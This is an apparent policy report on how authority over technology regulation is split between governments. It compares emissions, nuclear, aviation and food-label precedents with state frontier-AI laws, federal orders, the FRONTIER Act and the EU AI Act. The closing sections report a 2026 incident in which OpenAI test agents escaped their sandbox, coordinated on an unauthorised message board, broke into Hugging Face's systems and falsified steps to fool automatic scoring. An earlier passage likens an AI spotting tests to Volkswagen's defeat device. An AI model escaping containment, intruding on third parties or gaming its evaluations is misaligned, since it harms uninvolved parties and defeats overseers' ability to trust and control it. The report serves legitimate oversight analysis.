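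Since 1967 federal law has barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. California, which had standards first, can ask the EPA for a waiver. The agency must grant one unless California's decision is arbitrary, the state has no compelling need for its own standards, or its standards are inconsistent with federal requirements. Other states may adopt California's standards but must copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

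The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) reports that 17 states and the District of Columbia have adopted some of California's vehicle emission standards. Together with California, they account for about 40% of new cars and other light vehicles. California had submitted more than 100 waiver requests by 2025, and the EPA had denied only one.

Volkswagen cheated on US emissions tests from 2008, even though two regulators oversaw emissions. It sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

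*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that neither Volkswagen's required follow-up tests nor the EPA's own checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, showed a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring exhaust on the road in a study for a nonprofit. The EPA and California then investigated. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015 after both had demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

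Divided authority did not cause this failure. European regulators missed the same software, although their system relied more on government testing before sale. Regulators in both places depended on tests that the software could detect. An AI model that could distinguish a test from ordinary use might defeat official evaluations in the same way, regardless of which level of government ran them.

A different gap has been opening since February 2026, when the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) says manufacturers no longer have to measure or report these emissions either, so the federal government is giving up both information and control. The agency argues that Congress never authorized it to set these standards and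 that they could have no material effect on the climate.

However, the National Law Review reports that the EPA maintains states still may not regulate these emissions without a waiver. Congress repealed three of California's waivers in 2025, and in June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers to review. The EPA (2026) said that these four had national effects and that earlier administrations should have submitted them. Guillén (2026) writes in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* that repealing them would leave carmakers with no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

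California sued, and on September 2 a federal judge blocked the EPA's move while the case continues. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that lawmakers had been preparing to vote within weeks.

If the EPA is right about the law and the waivers end, no government will have the power to limit these emissions. In *Mozilla*, the FCC could not preempt state rules in a field it had chosen not to regulate. Here Congress wrote the ban on state standards into the statute, so the EPA can argue that the ban remains in force after the federal standards end. An AI law could avoid this problem by lifting its ban on state rules whenever the federal agency withdrew its own rules.

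### Nuclear power: safety inside the plant and outside it

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until a federal agency had approved a proven way to dispose of their waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) because it accepted that the ban's purpose was economic. A plant that ran out of room for spent fuel might have to shut down, which would make it a poor investment.

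Courts would probably have struck down the ban if California had said that it feared radiation. State officials therefore have a reason to present a safety concern as an economic one, just as a council member who fears radio waves has a reason to complain about the view. If Congress reserved AI safety for the federal government, states might similarly keep the power to refuse a data center over electricity costs but have no right to examine its models.

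The weakness in how authority over nuclear power was divided became obvious in March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and operators misread what was happening. Much of the reactor core was badly damaged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was in charge of safety inside the plant, while state and local governments were responsible for protecting people outside it.

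The NRC required evacuation planning only within two miles of a reactor, and would license one even if the state had no emergency plan. Pennsylvania required plans within five miles, but no community in that area had one. During the Three Mile Island accident, officials had to hurriedly prepare evacuations for 10 and 20 miles. Very little radiation reached the public, so the accident exposed the gap without causing a disaster. Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies 25 years earlier.

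Part of the failure had nothing to do with federalism. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators might make this kind of mistake, but the agency did not warn the utilities. A unitary government could just as easily have failed to pass on that warning. But it would have been less likely to license a reactor without checking the evacuation plans, since it would have been responsible for both licensing and evacuation planning.

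### Airlines: the closest precedent for a moratorium

Accidents also exposed the gap in aviation, where military and civilian aircraft flew under separate rules. After fatal collisions between them, Congress created a single federal aviation agency in 1958.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 cut back federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", because Congress wanted competition to decide them. The act is the best precedent for preempting state law while putting little in its place, but it was narrow and came after decades of experience. Bullock observes that a ban on all state laws about airplanes, which would have matched the AI moratorium in scope, would have been out of the question.

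The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 left federal safety rules in force and is not associated with any safety gap comparable to Three Mile Island, but it removed a second layer of consumer protection. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the act prevented states from policing misleading fare advertisements, which left passengers dependent on the federal Department of Transportation.

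### Food labels: one rule and many enforcers

In the late 1980s many states were considering their own rules for nutrition labels, and food manufacturers asked Congress to override them. State leaders feared that weak federal rules and distant enforcement would leave consumers unprotected. Congress addressed both concerns by writing strict rules that states could enforce but not change.

Fu and Phillips-Robins report no gap in this arrangement. Companies have a single standard to meet, and a state can enforce it when the federal agency does not. But states cannot correct the standard if it becomes outdated, which was also the problem with the radio emission limits.

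This approach would suit a federal law that required AI developers to publish safety information. Any state could check whether a developer had published it. Checking whether the information was true would be much harder than checking a food label. An inspector can buy a box of cereal and have a laboratory analyse it, but a state would need access to the AI model and people who knew how to test it.

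### Whether AI leaves time for gradual adjustment

All these divisions took shape over decades. Some supporters of broad preemption argue that AI is developing too fast for such a gradual process, and that a polarised Congress can no longer pass a series of narrow corrections. They add that early state rules may be hard to undo. Bullock considers these arguments reasonable but doubts that state laws have burdened developers much so far.

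Vermont's food labeling law suggests that Congress can still act quickly when a large industry wants it to, though Congress had two years' notice before the law took effect. The speed of change in AI is also an argument against a long ban on state laws. Bullock points out that ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote. He suggests that preemption of narrow categories should last about two years, compared with three in the House draft that Roll Call described.

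A more serious problem for the gradual approach is that gaps can take years to discover. Volkswagen's software went undetected for about seven years. If a model released alongside ChatGPT in late 2022 had a flaw that stayed hidden as long, nobody would find it until 2029. Aviation and nuclear regulators also learned from accidents that the country could survive, but it might not survive the worst AI failures. Gradual adjustment therefore depends on finding problems early through independent tests and incident reports. Congress could require both without first settling every question about state authority.

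### How far the comparison can be trusted

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of divided authority from the other differences between cars, reactors, aircraft and food. The cases are also not fully independent, since the same Congress and courts shaped several of them. Nor can we observe whether a single government would have planned evacuations better.

The choice of technologies is also biased towards successes. Cars and aircraft became ordinary industries, so gradual adjustment looks safe in hindsight. Such a list would omit a technology that early state rules had stifled, or one that had destroyed the society trying to govern it. Studies of preemption also overlook subjects on which Congress never made a general choice, such as laboratory biosafety, where the Reedley case exposed a gap.

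The known gaps are a biased sample, because historians can count only those that somebody found. For example, they know about Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software because a few researchers happened to test cars on the road.

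## Frontier AI laws: what each level of government can learn and order

A duty to report problems could reveal them sooner than a chance test like the one that exposed Volkswagen. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The federal government relies on voluntary testing, while Congress considers bills that would change who receives the reports and who can act on them.

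### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents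 in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

Anyone can read these publications, but other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. They matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the public report is due only on release.

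All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be a local police force, which could therefore learn of the most urgent incidents before the state office does.

The office must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company, demand another test or delay a release. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just counts as large, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

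The attorney general can also sue a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This makes the framework legally enforceable, but the company decides what goes in it. The company can weaken the framework without any official's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

From 2027 the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymises and combines the details of incidents. Legislators could not tell from such a summary whether the office had handled a particular warning well. The office or the attorney general may show them individual reports but does not have to, so the officials legislators might want to question control much of the evidence. Journalists cannot use California's public records law to get incident reports, because the reports are exempt.

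### Incidents that developers need not report

Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and the developer knew, the developer would have no duty to tell California until someone was hurt.

The only kind of incident developers must report before any harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. They must report it only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer judges whether the increase was material, and may prefer to conclude that it was not.

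Employees could report some of what the company leaves out. SB 53 protects staff who manage these risks when they report to the attorney general or directly to a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Both levels of government can then get information without relying on the company's own report or on each other. This depends on employees being willing to risk their careers, although the law lets them sue over retaliation.

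SB 53 also makes two exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so it would not cover foreseeable harm from the lawful military use of Grok that xAI described in court. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Secrecy terms in such a contract could therefore keep some information from California, perhaps without the federal agency intending it.

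### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes New York's definition of a critical safety incident, under which, as in California's, a loss of control must cause death or injury. New York will therefore receive reports about mostly the same events as California.

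*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act, so it may be able to clarify what a report must contain without waiting for the legislature. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can write rules only to accept federal reporting standards.

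Another difference, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, is that a large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. Large developers also share the cost of administering these filings. In November 2026 The Paypers reported that the state had opened registration. Officials can at least learn from the filings which companies to ask, whereas no authority in Reedley knew which company to ask about its laboratory.

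It is less clear who will enforce the act. In January, PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) assigned enforcement to the attorney general and oversight to the new office. After the amendments, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described the department itself as having broad enforcement authority. The attorney general and the department may both have a role. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. A company that fails to file its statement owes $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

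Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The attorney general, who can sue, therefore receives the reports directly. California's SB 53 implies that the state's attorney general will have access to incident reports, but does not require developers to send them to that office.

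Illinois is also the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that this duty begins in 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An auditor with access to a developer's records could notice something the developer's own report had omitted. But the audit checks whether the developer kept the promises in its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

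| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
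| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can enforce | Attorney general | Attorney general, and apparently the financial regulator | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws creates a licence or an approval step. If a state official reads a developer's report and concludes that the developer's next model is too dangerous to release, the official can ask the developer to wait, warn the public or look for a violation to sue over, but cannot order the developer to stop.

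### What cities and counties lose

SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois seems to have gone further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as reserving AI regulation to the state.

A California county can still apply its ordinary rules on noise, water and land use to a data center. But an ordinance requiring frontier developers to prove their model weights were safe from theft would probably be invalid. The clause therefore limits the use of security reviews in local siting decisions, at least in the state where several leading developers are based. A county could still ask who will operate the computers, since asking does not regulate how anyone manages risk.

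Few counties could have judged a developer's safety plan, so losing information may matter more to them than losing power. SB 53 lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" as possible recipients of incident reports, but not cities or counties. If a model helped someone attack hospitals or emergency call centres, local services would be among the first to respond, but only the 24-hour rule gives them a chance of hearing from the developer.

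California has barred its cities from regulating catastrophic risk but has not given any state agency the power to decide how much risk is acceptable. When Congress barred cities from judging radio emissions, it left that judgement to a federal agency that could set limits.

### What the federal government can learn

For a little over a year, the federal government could demand information from AI companies that no state can demand today. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe how they protected the training process and the weights, and share the results of their safety tests.

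The order also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and fast internal connections. Reaching that capacity would take roughly 100,000 chips that each peak at about 1,000 trillion operations per second. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, they would draw about 140 megawatts. A federal official could therefore have known which large data centers were suitable for training frontier models, and who was training them. The order did not let anyone block a model, and the reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

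Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to make some federal broadband money conditional on a state's AI policy. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself preempt any state law. That would take further agency action or a court ruling. The order's proposal for Congress would limit states' authority over AI models but exempt their data center rules.

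On Buzbee's account, such threats should discourage state officials, because another government may undo their work. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order. The order may have contributed to the act's weaker penalties or discouraged other states from acting, but both effects are hard to establish.

The federal government again addressed AI models directly on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed the order that provides for voluntary early access to them. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that agencies had until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, leads the decision on how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

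Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House withdrew that draft on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

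Because the definition focuses on hacking, it could miss a model that is unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at cyberattacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, partly fills this gap. Its agreements with major developers also cover biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), but they are voluntary, so a company can decline to make one.

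Voluntary testing may still give officials influence. A developer that depends on federal contracts or goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request to delay a release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order's framework voluntary in form but points to the institutions it builds, including a government-managed review period. In mid-2026, PYMNTS cited a Reuters report that government action affecting access to Anthropic's latest models had highlighted the lack of a formal federal framework.

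Officials who influence companies informally are difficult to hold to account. An agency that formally blocks a product usually has to give reasons that a court can review. An official who persuades a company to delay a product need not publish anything, and if the official fails to ask for a delay, outsiders may never know that there was a reason to. Responsibility is also spread across federal departments. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* lists Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce among those involved.

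### Can each level learn what the other knows?

State officials have no right to see what federal testers find. The process for deciding which models qualify is classified, so a state office may not know whether the federal government has examined a particular model. Its officials would also generally need security clearances to discuss the results.

Under SB 53, the developer must publish a report stating how far third parties were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, which might reveal that CAISI had tested the model. But the developer may redact details to protect national security or trade secrets. It must describe what it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years, though SB 53 does not expressly allow the emergency office to read that version.

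Information can move more easily from the states to the federal government. California's emergency office or attorney general may send incident reports to the federal government after strongly considering trade secrets and security, but neither they nor any federal official must start that exchange. Suppose a developer reported to California that a model had deceived its monitors, then offered a closely related model for federal testing. The testers would want to know about the earlier deception, but they might not see the report unless California or the company chose to share it.

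SB 53 also lets California accept a federal reporting system in place of its own. The emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then comply by following the federal standard, and breaking that standard violates California law.

This spares companies from reporting twice, but the federal standard does not have to require them to report to California. The state could end up with the power to punish a company for failing to report but without the reports that would help it notice the failure. It could avoid this by designating only federal standards under which states receive copies of the reports. The June 2026 order is unlikely to qualify for designation because it concerns testing before release and sets no standard for reporting incidents.

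This failure to share information happens because the laws are split between levels of government. A single government with the same laws would have both the incident reports and the test results, but it still couldn't stop a dangerous release. Stopping one would require a new law at some level of government.

### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes three years of preemption. Its contents page lists rules on transparency, independent audits and whistleblowers, along with a section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models.

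DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the three existing state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading fits the section's title better, since all three laws regulate developers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

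In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require every developer above 10^26 operations to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years would also have to publish a framework, register and pay for a yearly audit. The top tier, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need continuing assessment by a federally licensed private organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, estimates that this tier contains about five companies.

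The bill would close the largest gap in the state definitions by making any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, reportable whether or not someone was hurt. The licensed assessors would also judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, not only whether it followed its own plan. They would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first.

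Other provisions are weaker. Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The bill would also give the federal government a clear power to stop a model. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, a temporary order could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

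The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days and publish final ones, and a federal court could review them. The bill would make the Secretary much more accountable for acting too readily than for failing to act. An assessor who finds an imminent danger would have to refer it for a possible emergency order within 72 hours, but the Secretary could ignore the referral without explaining why. The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring the Secretary to send Congress a written reason for each refusal would be a small addition and would correct much of the imbalance.

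The bill would give states more information but less authority. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and internal-use summaries, and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. Food labels work similarly, with one set of rules and many enforcers. State emergency agencies, which might have to deal with the consequences of an incident, would have no right to the reports.

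The bill would bar state and local governments from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting. It does not define "new". If the word refers to obligations created after the bill becomes law, the three state laws would survive. If it means anything beyond the federal requirements, a duty to report to a state office might not survive. The sponsors' announcement (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026) promises a "uniform national standard" that prevents a patchwork of state rules, which favours the second reading. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for its preemption.

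The bill also leaves states some room to enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. A state law that let a governor suspend a dangerous model does not clearly fall within the three prohibited subjects, although a court might find that it conflicted with the federal emergency power. A state licensing system would almost certainly be invalid, because the bill specifically bars states from requiring approval before a model's release.

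One sponsor, Erin Houchin, argued in the announcement that an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week should not "stay behind closed doors". Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee vote and new language on containing models. The bill was still in committee in August, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

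Trahan's revisions of November 2026 would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, so Illinois could keep receiving its own reports. The revisions would also add corrective orders for dangers that are serious but not yet imminent. Under the July text, an assessor can recommend changes and the developer must reply, but Commerce can require those changes only through an emergency order.

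The Senate draft would instead override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, so the country would depend on one government's willingness to use that power. Combining a federal emergency power with minimum standards that states could exceed would keep the states as a second overseer. This would help most if the states had their own sources of information.

### The European Union

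Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems that companies build with them, such as software for screening job applicants. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise the system too. The act doesn't cover military or national security uses.

A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

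The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require access to the model, including its source code. If a provider breaks the rules or a test raises serious concerns, the Commission can require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

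Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office also needs enough skilled staff to use its legal powers. In 2026, the EU moved to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems, so national authorities will have less to enforce for now.

Under the act, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help. The office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. A national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model. American law has no equivalent for a state that suspects a problem with a model that federal agencies have tested.

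Accountability is weaker than these powers might suggest. The EU's Court of Justice can review a decision to fine a company or restrict a model, but a member of the public would find it much harder to challenge a decision not to act. The European Parliament can question the Commission and dismiss it as a whole, but dismissal is too drastic a penalty for one mishandled warning.

The table compares the authorities as of late 2026, including the two state laws that take effect in January.

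| Level | Sight: what it can learn | Power: what it can order | Answerability: who can demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cities and counties | Published documents and siting files; perhaps an urgent warning to local police | Conditions on land and buildings; no rules on catastrophic risk in California | Local voters, state courts and the state |
| California, New York and Illinois | Published frameworks, incident reports and internal-use summaries; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Penalties for breaking reporting rules or, in California, the developer's own framework; no power to block a release for being dangerous | State legislatures and voters, though much of the evidence is confidential |
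| US federal government | Whatever developers share voluntarily, plus classified test results | No general power to license or block models; informal pressure | Congress and voters, with little public information |
| EU member states | Information about systems they supervise, and model information on request | Corrections, withdrawal and fines for those systems | National parliaments and courts |
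| European Union | Notifications, incident reports, documents and its own tests | Safeguards, restriction or recall of a model, and fines | European Parliament and Court of Justice |

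## Which governments learned of the 2026 AI incidents, and what they did

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute. California's reporting law had been in force for about half a year, and federal agencies were still setting up voluntary testing. As far as the public knows, the break-ins injured nobody, so most legal reporting duties did not apply.

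### OpenAI's early warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Hundreds of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish.

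OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report of August 26, an internal team noticed around May 26 that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, made some repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how important the agents' messages were.

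The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public on July 16, when the attacker was still unknown, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the intrusion, noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on July 21.

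It is not publicly known when any government first learned of the incidents. OpenAI (2026) mentioned no report to a government in its first public statement. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The names of those authorities and the dates of contact are not public. Two days after the announcement, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment.

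### Was a report due?

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the break-in with the definition of a reportable incident shared by California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, so only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply. They concluded that the break-in might meet some of the conditions for this kind but probably not all. The hardest to show would be a material increase in catastrophic risk.

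KQED goes further, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better, because the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. On August 26, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 7% of the agent records METR evaluated contained steps that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. The agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scoring, so it is debatable whether this counts as deceiving OpenAI. But the case that a report was due looks stronger than it did at the hearing. In September the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident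 at an AI company, which suggests the office had not changed its mind.

The office might also have learned something from the summaries that large developers must send it on the risks of using their models internally. A research prototype that OpenAI used only internally was responsible for most of the break-in. No public information shows whether any summary mentioned the prototype.

Federal testers would probably have missed this prototype even if their voluntary scheme had been running. The scheme gives them access to a model shortly before its wider release, and OpenAI never intended to release this one.

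Suppose a law had required a report whenever agents escaped a developer's controls, even if nobody came to harm. Whether a government heard in time would then have depended on the deadline:

| Warning inside OpenAI | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26: team sees unauthorised internet access | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27: alert leads staff to a hacking test | June 30 | July 12 |
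| July 5: staff find that agents control an internal service | July 8 | July 20 |

The compromise of Hugging Face began on July 11. Reports on all three warnings would have been due before then under New York and Illinois's 72-hour deadline, but only the report on the May warning would have been due under California's 15-day deadline. This assumes that staff would have recognised each warning as an escape, which is doubtful for the one in May.

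Even a timely report might have changed little, because California's emergency office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing and no federal agency had clear power to do so. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports are of little use in a state agency with limited authority. They want states to share information about national security risks with the federal government, but note that some state laws restrict sharing developers' internal-use assessments.

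### Missing law or divided authority?

The state's narrow definition and OpenAI's slow response to its own warnings explain most of what went wrong. A single national government with the same law would have received no report either. It would have needed a broader reporting duty, the power to suspend testing, and staff able to judge whether the danger justified a suspension.

Divided authority may have contributed to the law's weakness. In 2024 eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about SB 1047, an earlier state bill, and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, although he had an interest in saying so and was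 running for Congress.

Two of those members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said in September that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better, but Congress had not passed any. This looks like one level of government discouraging another from acting and then not acting itself. The evidence for this is weak, however, because Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, arguing that a bill covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

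### METR's investigation

The most detailed outside account came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which investigated at OpenAI's request. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour from June 26 through July 13. This excluded the May warnings, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. METR therefore could not judge what OpenAI's managers should have done, the question an accountability forum would most want to ask.

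OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR said that, apart from the removals it disclosed, none affected its conclusions in an important way. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI cooperated more than the terms required and twice invited the investigators back after they raised questions or pointed out missing data.

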